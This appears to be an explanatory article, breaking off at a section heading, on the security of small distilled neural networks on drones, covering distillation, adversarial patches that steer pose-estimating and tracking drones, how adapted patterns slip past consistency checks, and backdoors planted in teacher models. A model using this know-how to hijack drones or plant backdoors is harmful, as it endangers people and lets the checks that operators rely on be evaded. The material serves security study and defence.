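# Security of distilled models on autonomous drones

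## Why drones carry small models, and how distillation makes them

A drone, or uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A person controls most drones by radio, but a growing number also run neural networks on an onboard computer to recognise objects, hold a route or follow written instructions. These networks, called onboard models to distinguish them from models that run on remote servers, have to be small. A common way to make a capable small network is knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". Research on the security of these models covers how an attacker can fool a student in flight, corrupt it during training, or copy it from a drone that has come down within the attacker's reach, and how much the proposed defences help.

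### Why the model has to be on the drone

The most obvious reason for drones to carry small models is that an enemy can jam their radio links. A drone that sends camera images to a data centre and waits for instructions is of little use once its radio is jammed, and in a war an enemy will try to jam it. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published by the AI policy institute GovAI in November 2026, centres on the resulting trade-off. The most capable models will probably run on computers away from the drone and depend on a link that an enemy can jam or exploit, while smaller models can work without the link but are less capable.

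Delay matters even where the radio works. Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots*. In their simulated indoor course, a drone flew at about 0.5 metres per second and could stray 2.5 metres before it was beyond recovery, so an answer that took longer than five seconds came too late. They ran several vision-language models (networks that take images and text together) on a desktop computer and on a laptop with half the graphics memory. A model with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers also known as weights, answered in 3.3 seconds on the desktop and completed every mission. On the laptop it took 31 seconds and completed 31% of them. A model with 1.8 billion parameters took 2.4 seconds on the laptop and completed 80%. However, only about one in six of the smaller model's answers came in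 a format the flight software could read. The software discarded the rest, and a conventional controller did most of the flying. The 80% is therefore better evidence that a fast model does little harm than that it helps.

Small drones can carry little weight, and a more capable model needs a chip that is heavier, more expensive and uses more power. GovAI therefore expects sophisticated autonomy to arrive first on remote computers and on small numbers of large, expensive drones, and later on cheap mass-produced ones. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of drones that follow language instructions, lists running large models on constrained hardware among the main obstacles to real use. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first model to pass a drone benchmark from the company Andon Labs (Bloj, 2026, *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI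 peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*), but a model of that class runs in a data centre. GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before most drones can hold a system as capable as today's best, provided that hardware limits and the trend in model efficiency stay as they are. This estimate considers only memory, not whether such a model would fly a drone well or fast enough. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, drone autonomy still requires significant pilot involvement.

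Moving the model onto the drone removes the dependence on the link but creates new security problems. When a model runs on a server, an operator or a monitoring program can watch its outputs and step in. On a drone that has lost contact, nobody sees an error until the drone has acted on it. Repairs are also slower, because a company can replace a faulty model on its servers in an afternoon, but a drone in the field keeps its old weights until somebody reconnects it. The weights are also stored on the drone, so an enemy who recovers the wreck may also recover the model. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried an unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026).

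The risk of theft already affects which models drone builders can get. GovAI thinks the leading American companies may refuse to let their models run in combat zones because the models could be stolen. That would leave open-weight models, which anybody can download and adapt, and the best of those come from China. The hardware is just as widely shared. Nvidia's Jetson modules are the most widely used chips for onboard autonomy, and GovAI notes that America's adversaries in China and Russia use them too.

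### What fits on a drone in 2026

*OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, late 2026) presents a vision-language-action model with one billion parameters, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into flight movements. It generates the next twelve waypoints ten times a second on a Jetson Orin NX computer carried by a commercial quadcopter. In flights at ten real sites, it followed a little over half of its instructions. Four rival navigation models did not fit into the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

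Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the other system, described in *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments*, by compressing larger models. They stored the numbers at low precision, discarded three quarters of the image fragments before the most computationally intensive part of the calculation, and rewrote the software to suit the chip. These changes made the models 7.1 to 9.4 times faster on a computing module of about 80 grams. Their model picks a destination twice a second, while a conventional planner, running more than 200 times a second, steers around obstacles. The high success rate is partly due to the planner, which prevented collisions regardless of the model's output.

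Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LiteVLA-H*, got about 20 action outputs a second from a network of only 256 million parameters, though they timed the network without the camera, flight controller or airframe. Xu, Wang and Wan (2026), in *AeroDPO*, found in simulation that a 2-billion-parameter model with sharper images could match a 7-billion-parameter one while using 5 gigabytes of memory instead of 17. *Hybrid Distillation with CoT Guidance for Edge-Drone Control Code Generation* (2026) describes student models of a billion parameters or less that write drone-control code at least forty times faster than their teacher model.

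| Work | Parameters | Main way of saving computation | Where it ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1 billion | Small base model, compressed flight history | Jetson Orin NX, in flight | 160 of 300 flights succeeded |
| Wu and colleagues | 2 to 7 billion | Low-precision numbers, fewer image fragments | Jetson Orin NX, in flight | 91 of 101 tests passed |
| Williams and colleagues | 256 million | Small base model | Jetson AGX Orin, timing test | 19.7 actions per second |
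| Xu and colleagues | 2 billion | Small base model, sharper images | Desktop graphics card, simulation | 41% success on unfamiliar maps |
| *Hybrid Distillation with CoT Guidance for Edge-Drone Control Code Generation* | Up to 1 billion | Distillation | Desktop graphics card | 400–595 tokens per second, teacher 9.85 |

The success rates can't be compared with one another because the tasks and the definitions of success differ, but they are relevant to GovAI's point that small models are narrow. Small models may lose very little performance within their narrow job. For example, on questions about aerial images, Liu and colleagues' model matched or beat three general models, including GPT-5.5, in 14 of 15 comparisons.

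None of these tests involved an attacker, but the failures are more worrying for security than the averages. The model of Liu and colleagues mostly failed by flying to the wrong building or turning too far, and it could not detect that its heading errors were adding up. A human observer stopped the flights that clearly left the route, but a jammed drone has no such observer. Xu and colleagues found that their small model, trained purely to imitate expert flights, hit something in 47% of episodes on unfamiliar maps. Small size was probably not the cause, since a version twice as large, with coarser images, collided in 55%. They attribute the collisions to the imitation training, because expert flights contain no examples of recovering from a mistake. Training the model on pairs of bad and corrected manoeuvres raised its success rate to 49% and reduced collisions.

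### How distillation works

Distillation in its present form dates from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. The idea is easiest to follow for a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. Its last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each category. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It divides each logit *z* by a number *T*, the temperature, raises *e* to the result, and scales everything to add up to one:

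pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is normally 1. Suppose the teacher receives an aerial photograph of a truck and produces logits of 5 for "truck", 3 for "bus" and 0 for "tree". At T = 1, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01 (they sum to slightly more than 1 because of rounding). At T = 4, they are about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. The order stays the same, but the gaps narrow. "Truck" is more than seven times as probable as "bus" at T = 1, but only about 1.6 times as probable at T = 4.

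A human would label the same photograph simply "truck", which treats "bus" and "tree" as equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities, or soft labels, carry more information. A student can learn from the second set of soft labels that this truck looks a lot like a bus and less like a tree, and it gets a similar comparison from every picture it trains on. The ranking is the same at T = 1, but the probability of "tree" is so close to zero that it hardly affects training. Raising the temperature makes the small probabilities large enough to affect what the student learns.

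The procedure runs as follows.

1. Engineers train a teacher, or download one.
2. They pass a collection of inputs through the teacher and record its probabilities at a raised temperature. For this step the inputs need no human labels.
3. They pass the same inputs through the student.
4. They calculate a loss, a single number for how far the student is from where it should be, and adjust the student's weights to reduce it. They repeat this over the whole collection, usually many times.
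5. They leave the teacher behind and install the student, which runs at T = 1.

The loss in the fourth step has two parts:

L = (1 − a) × CE(true label, student at T = 1) + a × T² × KL(teacher at T ‖ student at T)

CE is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct label is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives that label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student. For teacher probabilities *p* and student probabilities *q*, it is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all categories, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the teacher relative to the label. Raising the temperature shrinks the adjustments that come from the KL term, roughly in proportion to 1/T². The factor T² corrects for this, so that the teacher's influence doesn't fade just as its soft labels become informative.

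Distillation can still improve a student that already classifies an image correctly. Suppose a student produces logits of 4, 1 and 1 for the truck photograph. It gives "truck" a probability of 0.91, higher than the teacher's, so the cross-entropy is only about 0.09. But it gives "bus" and "tree" equal probabilities, which the teacher does not. At T = 4 the student's probabilities are 0.51, 0.24 and 0.24, and their divergence from the teacher's is about 0.031, which becomes 0.50 when multiplied by 16. With *a* at one half, more than four fifths of the loss comes from this divergence, mainly because the student doesn't match the teacher's relative probabilities for the two wrong answers.

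Builders of aerial models add to this recipe. *AVION* (2026) trains an aerial image classifier on cross-entropy plus a term that matches the teacher's whole distribution, and adds two terms that pull the student's internal representations of images and text towards the teacher's. In *Spatial Belief Tracking with Offline Vision-Language Distillation for Active Geo-Localization* (2026), the teacher uses context from the complete aerial scene, while the student gets only the part the drone has seen so far. Neither design uses the teacher after training.

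For models that produce text, distillation makes the same comparison for each token, or word fragment. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open-weight vision-language models from Alibaba, describes two phases of distillation. The student first trains on teachers' answers. It then writes its own, and training reduces the KL divergence between its token probabilities and the teacher's. The developers distilled using only text, so this training acted on the language part of the network.

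Many drone builders therefore start from a distilled model, even if they distil nothing themselves. Wu and colleagues built on Qwen3-VL-4B and Xu and colleagues on Qwen3-VL-2B, and the Alibaba report describes distillation as its method for that family's lightweight models. For the preceding text-only family, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists six student models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and two teachers, of 32 and 235 billion. Liu and colleagues state that they used no distillation when they put their model on the drone, but Alibaba may have used it to train the underlying model, Qwen3.5-0.8B.

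"Distillation" also covers methods with other aims and other kinds of teacher. In *ImagineUAV* (2026), the student imitates a slow image-generating network in fewer calculation steps, to make the model faster but not necessarily smaller. *Exp2VLA* (Dang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2026) distils expert flight controllers into a single language-guided model, so the teacher is a set of control strategies. Williams and colleagues include an optional term that keeps their model close to its own earlier version, so that learning to fly does not erase its ability to describe a scene. A claim that a drone runs a "distilled model" is therefore incomplete unless it says what the teacher was.

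### Quantisation and pruning

Distillation trains a student network, which may have an entirely different structure from its teacher. Two other ways of saving memory, quantisation and pruning, modify a trained network and keep most of what is in it. Quantisation stores the network's weights as low-precision numbers. Four billion weights at 16 bits each fill 8 gigabytes, half the memory of the Orin NX that Liu and colleagues flew; at 4 bits each they fill 2. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, ideally those that matter least, so that the chip can skip them.

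Distillation combines well with quantization. *Gated Relational Alignment via Confidence-based Distillation for Efficient VLMs* (2026) uses a teacher with 8 billion parameters to train a Qwen3-VL student with 2 billion. Distillation raised the student's average benchmark score from 67.3 to 76.7, slightly above the teacher's 76.3, and a 4-bit version trained with the same method still scored 75.0. In *Quantize the Target, Quantize the Drafter* (2026), a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-4B learns to imitate the 16-bit original and so recovers some of the performance it lost to rounding.

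A quantised network is the original with its numbers rounded, so it probably keeps most of the original's security weaknesses. A distilled student may have learned from its teacher only through the teacher's outputs, so it is much less obvious which weaknesses it inherits, and finding out requires experiments.

### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker can target a model at five successive stages between the laboratory and flight.

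1. **The teacher.** Somebody may tamper with a large model before anyone distils it, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern sets off. A developer who downloads an open-weight teacher has little chance of checking billions of weights by hand.
2. **The distillation data.** Whoever can alter the inputs, or the teacher's recorded answers, can alter what the student learns. Other models now write much of this kind of material. GPT-5 wrote the instructions and questions for Liu and colleagues, and 200 human annotators checked them and rejected 40%. Wu and colleagues had one model rewrite flight instructions and a second model check the result.
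3. **Camera and sensor input.** In flight the attacker can leave the model alone and change what reaches it. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that the model gives a wrong output, and an adversarial patch achieves this with a printed pattern in the camera's view. False satellite-navigation signals attack a different sensor.
4. **The stored weights.** With the drone in hand, an attacker can try to read the model out of its memory. Recovering a model's weights or behaviour without the owner's permission is model extraction.
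5. **The running chip.** Encrypted storage does not end the matter, because a working chip gives off electromagnetic and other signals that depend on what it is computing. Such a signal is a side channel, and it can reveal parts of the model.

The attacker's options at the third point depend on how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which change to the input will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and has to probe the model from outside or work on a substitute. The substitute is useful only if attacks transfer, meaning that an attack computed on one model also succeeds against a different one.

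The difference between black-box and white-box attacks matters more for a student model on a drone than for a model on a guarded server, because capturing one drone can give an attacker white-box access to the model on every other drone that carries the same weights. Even without capturing a drone, an attacker can download the open-weight model the builder started from and use it as a close approximation of the target. A student trained to match a public teacher's outputs might also share the teacher's mistakes, although agreement on ordinary images does not guarantee agreement on doctored ones.

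Very few experiments test a distilled model on a drone under a physical attack, so each of the nine case descriptions below lists which of these conditions the case meets. Distillation matters because a finding about an ordinary small network may not hold for a distilled one. Running the model on a drone matters because a desktop graphics card doesn't have the drone's tight limits on memory and time, which shape both attacks and defences. The code-writing students in the table above were made for drones but tested on a desktop, so they don't meet this condition. An attack is physical if the attacker works on real objects, such as a printed sheet below the flight path or a probe held against a chip. Editing an image file is much easier, and it avoids the glare, blur and changing angles that affect how a printed pattern looks to the camera, but it requires access to the camera feed.

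## Printed images that steer a drone in flight

An attacker who can't touch a drone's computer can still put an adversarial patch in front of its camera. Against a classifier, a successful patch produces a wrong label. A drone that follows a person uses a network that outputs a position or a box around the person. The flight controller acts on that output many times a second, so a patch that changes it also moves the drone. The two attacks below aim for a particular wrong output, and so for a particular movement, whereas earlier attacks on the navigation network DroNet only pushed its outputs away from the correct ones.

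### How a wrong pose becomes a wrong movement

PULP-Frontnet is a network that keeps a 27-gram drone hovering in front of a person. Palossi, Zimmerman and colleagues built it for the Crazyflie 2.1, a quadcopter ten centimetres across (*Fully Onboard AI-powered Human-Drone Pose Estimation*, 2021). The largest of its three versions has about 300,000 weights and needs half a megabyte of memory. The network is old for the field but still in use. *Training on the Fly* (2024) used it as the starting point for networks that keep learning aboard the drone, and *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey, lists it among the methods ready for deployment on drones of this size.

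The network takes a small greyscale image and outputs the person's pose as four numbers: how far ahead the person is, how far to the side, how far up or down, and which way they are facing. The flight software converts this pose into a fixed frame of reference and combines it with earlier estimates in a Kalman filter, a standard method for smoothing noisy measurements. It then works out the point at a set distance in front of the person and commands a velocity towards it. A faster control loop adjusts the motors.

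If the set distance is 1.5 metres and a person stands 1.5 metres away, facing the drone, correct outputs keep the drone where it is. If a patch shifts the sideways output by half a metre and leaves the other three unchanged, the point in front of the person also shifts by half a metre, and the drone flies there. If the patch were then removed, the network would place the person correctly and the drone would return. But if the patch moves with the drone, so that it stays in the same part of the image, the network repeats the error and the drone keeps moving. The Kalman filter offers little protection because it treats the network's errors as random noise that averages out to zero, which doesn't happen when the error is always in the same direction.

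In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) mounted two patches on a second drone, one on each side, and the drone turned to show one or the other. At each moment, its software chose the patch and position that should bring the victim closest to where the attacker wanted it. The attack was white-box because they computed the patches from the published weights of the victim's model, PULP-Frontnet. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) had earlier developed the idea with a single patch in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, but tested it only on stored images.

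In the flight tests, the attacker's chosen path was a smooth curve that swung half a metre to either side. Hanfeld and colleagues measured the victim's mean distance from this path in three situations:

- With only a person present, so that the victim did its normal job, the distance was 0.57 metres.
- With only the attacking drone present, it was 0.47 metres.
- With both present, it was 0.34 metres.

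The apparent best result, 0.34, is the hardest to interpret. Hanfeld and colleagues note that in the second half of that flight the person drew the victim away from the attacking drone, and the person's own route happened to bring the victim closer to the chosen path. The flight with the attacker alone doesn't have this problem, but it improved on the flight without an attacker by only ten centimetres, on a path one metre wide, and the distance had a standard deviation of about 24 centimetres. They attribute the large errors to drag from the printed sheets, which slowed the attacking drone.

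The flights are decent evidence that a patch can distract a drone from the person it should follow, but much weaker evidence for the "full control" over the drone that Hanfeld and colleagues describe as the aim. A better test would have the person walk the same route with and without the attacker.

### Whether a patch survives quantisation

The Crazyflie's add-on processor has no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, so it runs an 8-bit quantised version of PULP-Frontnet. An attacker who computes a patch on the full-precision version needs it to work on the quantised one. Hanfeld and colleagues tested this on stored images. They computed patches on each version by four methods and tried all of them on the quantised version. The loss in the table is the average distance between the position the attacker wanted and the position the network output, so a lower loss means a better attack.

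| How the method treats the pattern and its place in the image | Loss of patches computed on the full-precision network | Loss of patches computed on the quantised network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: improves the pattern only, at random places | 0.401 | 0.162 |
| Split: improves them in turn | 0.192 | 0.048 |
| Hybrid: improves both together, then the place alone | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| Joint: improves both together | 0.052 | 0.046 |

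With the fixed method, a patch from the full-precision network missed by about two and a half times as much as one computed directly on the target, but with the joint method the difference was small. Rounding errors, which Hanfeld and colleagues had expected to weaken the patches, can't explain why two methods did much worse after transfer and the other two hardly changed, because the rounding was the same for all four. Results for the fixed and split methods also varied widely between runs, so some of those patches probably transferred well and others very poorly.

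The joint and hybrid rows matter most to a defender because an attacker can choose the method. They suggest that quantisation gives almost no protection against a well-made patch. An attacker who has the public full-precision model doesn't need the exact numbers stored on the chip.

Hanfeld and colleagues tested a physical attack on a drone, but the network they attacked, PULP-Frontnet, is not a distilled model, so their result is not evidence about teachers and students. Palossi and colleagues trained PULP-Frontnet to match poses measured by a motion-capture system, in which twelve cameras in a ten-metre room recorded markers on the drone and on the person. A network called Proximity, which has about four times as many weights and does the same job on a remote computer, could plausibly have served as the teacher. Palossi and colleagues drew on its design and compared their results with it,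 but they did not train on its outputs.

The two versions of PULP-Frontnet are also much more alike than most teachers and students. Palossi and colleagues made the quantised version by rounding the trained weights and then training a little further on the same images, so the two have the same structure and started from the same weights, which is often not true of a teacher and its student. Good transfer between them is therefore weak evidence that a patch computed on a teacher would work on its student.

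The table is still useful to anyone who wants to test that. A researcher who had tried only the fixed method would have concluded that quantisation is a fairly good defence. Similarly, if one kind of attack on a teacher fails against its student, the failure may be due to the attack rather than the student.

### FlyTrap and the size of a box

Most drones that follow people use a simpler method than estimating a full pose. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked this method with a patterned umbrella. The group, at the University of California, Irvine, presented the work at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026.

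The user selects a person by drawing a box on the controller's screen. A tracking network searches each new camera frame for the same person and outputs a new box and a confidence score. The flight software turns and shifts the drone to keep the box in the middle of the picture, and moves it forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. When the person walks away, the box shrinks, and the drone advances until the box returns to its original size.

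This works because of how a camera forms an image. In the simplest model, an object of real height *s* at distance *d* has a height in the picture of

p = f × s / d

where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Take a person 1.7 metres tall, 12 metres away, and a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The box is about 142 pixels high, and the drone tries to keep it there. Now the person opens the umbrella, and the tracker locks onto a part of the pattern only 42.5 centimetres high. The box drops to about 35 pixels. To bring it back to 142, the drone has to fly to a distance of three metres. In general, the drone ends up at its starting distance multiplied by the size of the part it has locked onto and divided by the size of the person.

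The loop does not measure distance independently, so it cannot distinguish a small object nearby from a large one far away. Earlier attacks on trackers mostly made them lose their target, which a drone operator can fix by selecting the target again. An attacker who pulls the drone closer can catch it, interfere with its sensors from short range, or hit it.

A pattern that always shrinks the box by the same amount pulls the drone in only part of the way, and in the example the drone would stop at three metres. Xie and colleagues therefore also computed progressive patterns, which make the tracker lock onto a smaller and smaller part of the pattern as the camera approaches. Each advance shrinks the box again, which makes the drone advance further.

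### Results by hand and in flight

Xie and colleagues tested the attack in two very different ways, and the headline 100% success rate comes from the easier one. They built a drone with a Jetson Orin Nano computer and ran four publicly available tracking networks on it. Three were convolutional networks of the SiamRPN family, and the fourth, MixFormer, used the newer transformer design. The drone never took off. For safety, and to make distances easier to measure, a person carried it towards the umbrella until the box had regained its original size. The attack was white-box, and the test used the same place and target person as the videos on which they had computed the patterns.

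The researchers counted three outcomes: the drone coming within 9 metres, the range of a net gun; within 6 metres, the range of a known attack that projects light into a drone's cameras; and within half a metre, close enough to hit. In the black-box tests, they flew three consumer drones ten times each. Xie explained in *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) that they chose these models because they were state of the art for consumers and had a significant market share.

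| Test | Target | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, carried by hand, progressive pattern | MixFormer and one SiamRPN tracker | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| White-box, carried by hand, ordinary pattern | All four trackers | 100% | 86–100% | 0% |
| Black-box, in flight | DJI Mini 4 Pro | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Black-box, in flight | DJI Neo | Already inside | Already inside | 60% |
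| Black-box, in flight | HoverAir X1 | Already inside | Already inside | 80% |

The white-box figures for 9 metres are weaker evidence than they appear, because the trials began at seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, and some met the 9-metre criterion before anyone opened an umbrella. The half-metre column is more informative and gives good evidence that the progressive design matters. The drone came all the way in with that design but always stopped short without it. However, a person carrying a drone doesn't reproduce the speed of flight, the motion blur or any safety checks in the flight software.

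The consumer drone flights are better evidence of a real danger, although their success rates are lower. Each drone made only ten flights, so with six successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The Neo and the HoverAir X1 also follow people from only about two metres, so they had little distance to cover before a crash, whereas the Mini 4 Pro started from 12 metres. UC Irvine (2026) announced that the attack could pull drones close enough to catch with a net or make them crash. The Mini 4 Pro came into net range but never crashed, while the two lighter drones crashed but had been in net range from the start.

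Xie and colleagues checked in two ways whether the pattern itself was responsible. None of the three drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests, and another printed umbrella, similar in brightness to the successful one, also had no effect. A screen recording from the DJI controller shows the tracking box settling on a small part of the umbrella while the drone descends and flies forward, as the explanation predicts.

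Like the flying patches, FlyTrap was a physical attack on drones, and the consumer drones were in flight. It is unclear whether the trackers it attacked were distilled models. Xie and colleagues mention no distillation in the four public trackers and had no access to the inner workings of the commercial ones.

### Why only one umbrella transferred

The only printed umbrella that worked on the consumer drones carried an ordinary, non-progressive pattern computed on MixFormer. Tests on recorded video help to explain why. An attack succeeded on a frame in these tests if the tracker's box lay inside the umbrella, had shrunk enough and still had a high enough confidence score. The percentages are averages over a range of thresholds for shrinkage and confidence.

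Xie and colleagues' progressive patterns succeeded more often than ordinary ones on the tracker they were computed for (53.6% against 33.9%), but less often on other trackers (4.0% against 13.1%). The ordinary pattern computed for MixFormer transferred best, succeeding 18.2% of the time on other trackers. The white-box crash results and the black-box flights therefore come from umbrellas with different kinds of pattern, and nobody has shown a progressive pattern working on a commercial drone.

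Xie and colleagues suggest two reasons for the success of the MixFormer pattern. Earlier research had found that attacks computed on transformers tend to transfer better than attacks computed on convolutional networks. The pattern also looks like a standing person. If that resemblance explains the success, the umbrella may work more as a decoy than as an adversarial example, by putting a small picture of a person where the larger, real person had been visible.

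The video tests give this some support. Xie and colleagues also pasted photographs of the target person onto the umbrella, which needs no knowledge of machine learning. With the same person in the same place, the photographs succeeded 36.0% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary patterns. With a different person in a different place, they succeeded 12.6% of the time, compared with 34.0% for the progressive patterns. Flying the consumer drones against a printed photograph would help to distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters for defence because training a network to resist strange patterns may not help much against a picture that actually looks like a person.

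In the quantisation test, the best patches lost little of their effect between the two versions of PULP-Frontnet, which share an origin, whereas the FlyTrap attacks lost most of theirs between four trackers that do the same job with different weights. Transfer between a teacher and its student probably falls between these two results, because the student is trained to match its teacher's outputs but need not share its weights. This is only a guess, as neither group tested a teacher and its student.

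### Consistency checks and other countermeasures

Some defences compare a network's output with other evidence and raise an alarm when the two disagree. Developers designed these consistency checks mainly for self-driving cars. Xie and colleagues tested three of them, each against an attack adapted to that check.

PercepGuard classifies an object by how the shape and position of its box change over ten frames. It should raise an alarm if a tracked pedestrian stops moving like one. It caught the original attack 60.7% of the time, but caught the adapted attack, whose patterns kept the box in a person's proportions, 2.8% of the time.

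VOGUES runs an object detector and a body-posture estimator and compares their results with the tracker's. This makes an attack harder, because one pattern has to mislead several networks. The alarm rate fell only from 88.8% to 52.4%. Xie and colleagues still count this as a success for the attack, because an ordinary umbrella set off the alarm 66.3% of the time. Their comparison is fair if the drone has to keep following people who carry umbrellas. However, normal tracking without an umbrella set off the alarm only 3.7% of the time, so an operator who can accept false alarms in the rain would still get useful warnings from VOGUES.

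VisionGuard monitors the drone's motion for sudden changes and does not use the camera image. In simulation, the attack went undetected at every alarm setting, including some at which normal flight set off the alarm. Even under attack, the tracker's bounding box changes smoothly from frame to frame, so the drone moves smoothly too. The test used only one attack sequence of about 13 seconds.

All three tests assumed an attacker who knew the tracking network and could plan for the defence, and adapting the patterns lowered the attack's success rate by at most about ten percentage points. The umbrella that worked on the consumer drones was not prepared this way. Against MixFormer, the unadapted attack set off PercepGuard 78.0% of the time and VOGUES 93.7%. The checks might therefore still stop an attacker who doesn't know what is inside the drone, though Xie and colleagues did not test this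 on the consumer drones.

Xie and colleagues also considered defences that change the model or its input. They know of no adversarial training (training on attacked images) or method with a mathematical guarantee for this kind of tracking, because such work has concentrated on preventing wrong labels. Blurring or otherwise altering the image fails against patterns designed to survive such changes. One defence for trackers cleans each frame, but its repeated calculations are much slower than the tracking. This is a serious drawback on a drone, because a tracker that falls behind is more likely to lose its target. Other researchers avoid this delay by using distillation to make the small model resistant to patches beforehand.

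A more direct remedy is to measure the distance. DroneXL (2026) argues that a software update may not be enough, because the drones rely on the camera alone, and suggests checking the tracker against satellite navigation, motion sensors or depth sensors. Satellite navigation would help less than a depth sensor, because it would only show the drone flying forward, as it also does when it really is following someone who walks away. A depth sensor would measure three metres where the size of the box implies twelve. According to DroneXL, the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors, so it has nothing to compare with the camera. Xie and colleagues suspect that the lighter drones also lack software checks that the Mini 4 Pro has, which would explain why only the lighter ones crashed. The difference in starting distance could also explain this.

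### How the manufacturers responded

Xie and colleagues informed DJI and HoverAir before they published. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* reports that a DJI spokesperson confirmed receiving the findings but declined to comment on the uses described because DJI's products "are not intended for military purposes". This doesn't answer the main concern, because the tested drones were consumer models doing what their makers advertise. None of the press reports on FlyTrap cited here includes a comment from HoverAir.

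In May 2026, DJI (2026) published a security assessment that it had commissioned from the American firm OnDefend, which found no "viable pathways for hijacking or weaponization". The assessment covered different models from the FlyTrap study, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E, and the tests it lists concern software, hardware and radio signals. Nobody appears to have shown the drones a misleading image. A drone can pass all of these tests and still follow an umbrella, because FlyTrap doesn't break into the drone but shows its camera a misleading image, which the software processes as designed.

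### The case for protecting people from stalkers

Xie and colleagues call FlyTrap an attack but argue that the person holding the umbrella may be the one who needs protection. They cite a man from Canonsburg, Pennsylvania, who faced stalking charges after allegedly using a drone to follow a woman. Making such a drone lose its target helps only until the operator selects the person again. Pulling it down stops it for good, and the captured drone may contain flight records that help identify its pilot. An umbrella also needs no radio equipment and attracts little attention. When Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people, about 5% picked the patterned umbrella as the most suspicious of nine.

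Alfred Chen, who co-led the research, made the same case to Magill (2026) in *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own*. He called the discovery neutral and a "double-edged sword", and said it could help ordinary people protect themselves when others follow them with drones. He added that he had recently had a daughter and that the problem felt critical to him.

An umbrella that protects a stalking victim from a drone can also help a fugitive. UC Irvine names criminals escaping police drones and interference with border patrols as possible uses. Protective and criminal uses are hard to separate technically. If DJI changes its tracking so that a suspect can't pull down a police drone, the umbrella also stops working for a stalking victim. The researchers made such a change more likely by reporting the flaw to the manufacturers.

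The umbrella is so far an unreliable means of self-defence. It affects only automatic tracking, so it would do nothing against a stalker who steers by hand. A victim would rarely know which tracker the drone uses, and the Mini 4 Pro stayed out of net range in four flights out of ten. Even when the umbrella works, it puts the victim at risk by bringing the drone towards them, sometimes at high speed.

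The threat to police drones is also unproven, since Xie and colleagues tested no police or border drones. Their patterns worked on video from up to 20 metres and possibly from 30 or 40. The researchers note that a Skydio drone made for the police can read a number plate from about 250 metres. At that distance, an umbrella may be too small in the picture to have any effect.

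## Backdoors passed to a student image model

The patches and umbrellas exploited errors that the networks already made. Somebody who can reach a model before it flies can instead train a new error into it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour of this kind. The model works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it gives the output the attacker chose. Take a classifier *K*, an image *x* with correct label *y*, a trigger *t* and a target class *c*. If P stands for the share of images and ε and δ are small numbers, the usual definition has two conditions:

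P[K(x) = y] ≥ 1 − ε

P[K(x with t) = c] ≥ 1 − δ

In words, the model labels almost all ordinary images correctly and assigns almost all images with the trigger to the target class, whatever they show. The share in the second line is the attack success rate. Wang and Zhao (2025) add in *BackWeak* that a harmless model should hardly react to the trigger. If it does, the trigger is an adversarial example, and the attacker didn't need to tamper with the model.

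Backdoors are hard to find because a developer who measures accuracy on ordinary images sees nothing wrong. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists poisoned training images and tampered weight files among the ways to insert a backdoor. Anyone who downloads a teacher model is exposed to both kinds of attack.

### Why distillation seemed to remove backdoors

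In the classic backdoor attack, an attacker stamps a trigger on some of the teacher's training images and labels them all as the target class. The developer then trains the student only on their own clean images, labeled with the teacher's predictions. The teacher would still misclassify an image containing the trigger, but none of the clean images contains it, so the student is never trained on the wrong answer.

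Experiments support this reasoning for ordinary backdoors. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, planted four well-known types in teachers trained on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacks succeeded between 96.4% and 99.98% of the time in the teachers, but less than 1% of the time in students distilled on clean images. *INK* (2023) had already found that four standard backdoors mostly failed after distillation.

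The reasoning assumes that the teacher's answers to clean images contain no trace of the backdoor and that nothing in the distillation data acts as a trigger. Researchers have since shown that both assumptions can fail.

### BackWeak: a trace in the teacher's ordinary answers

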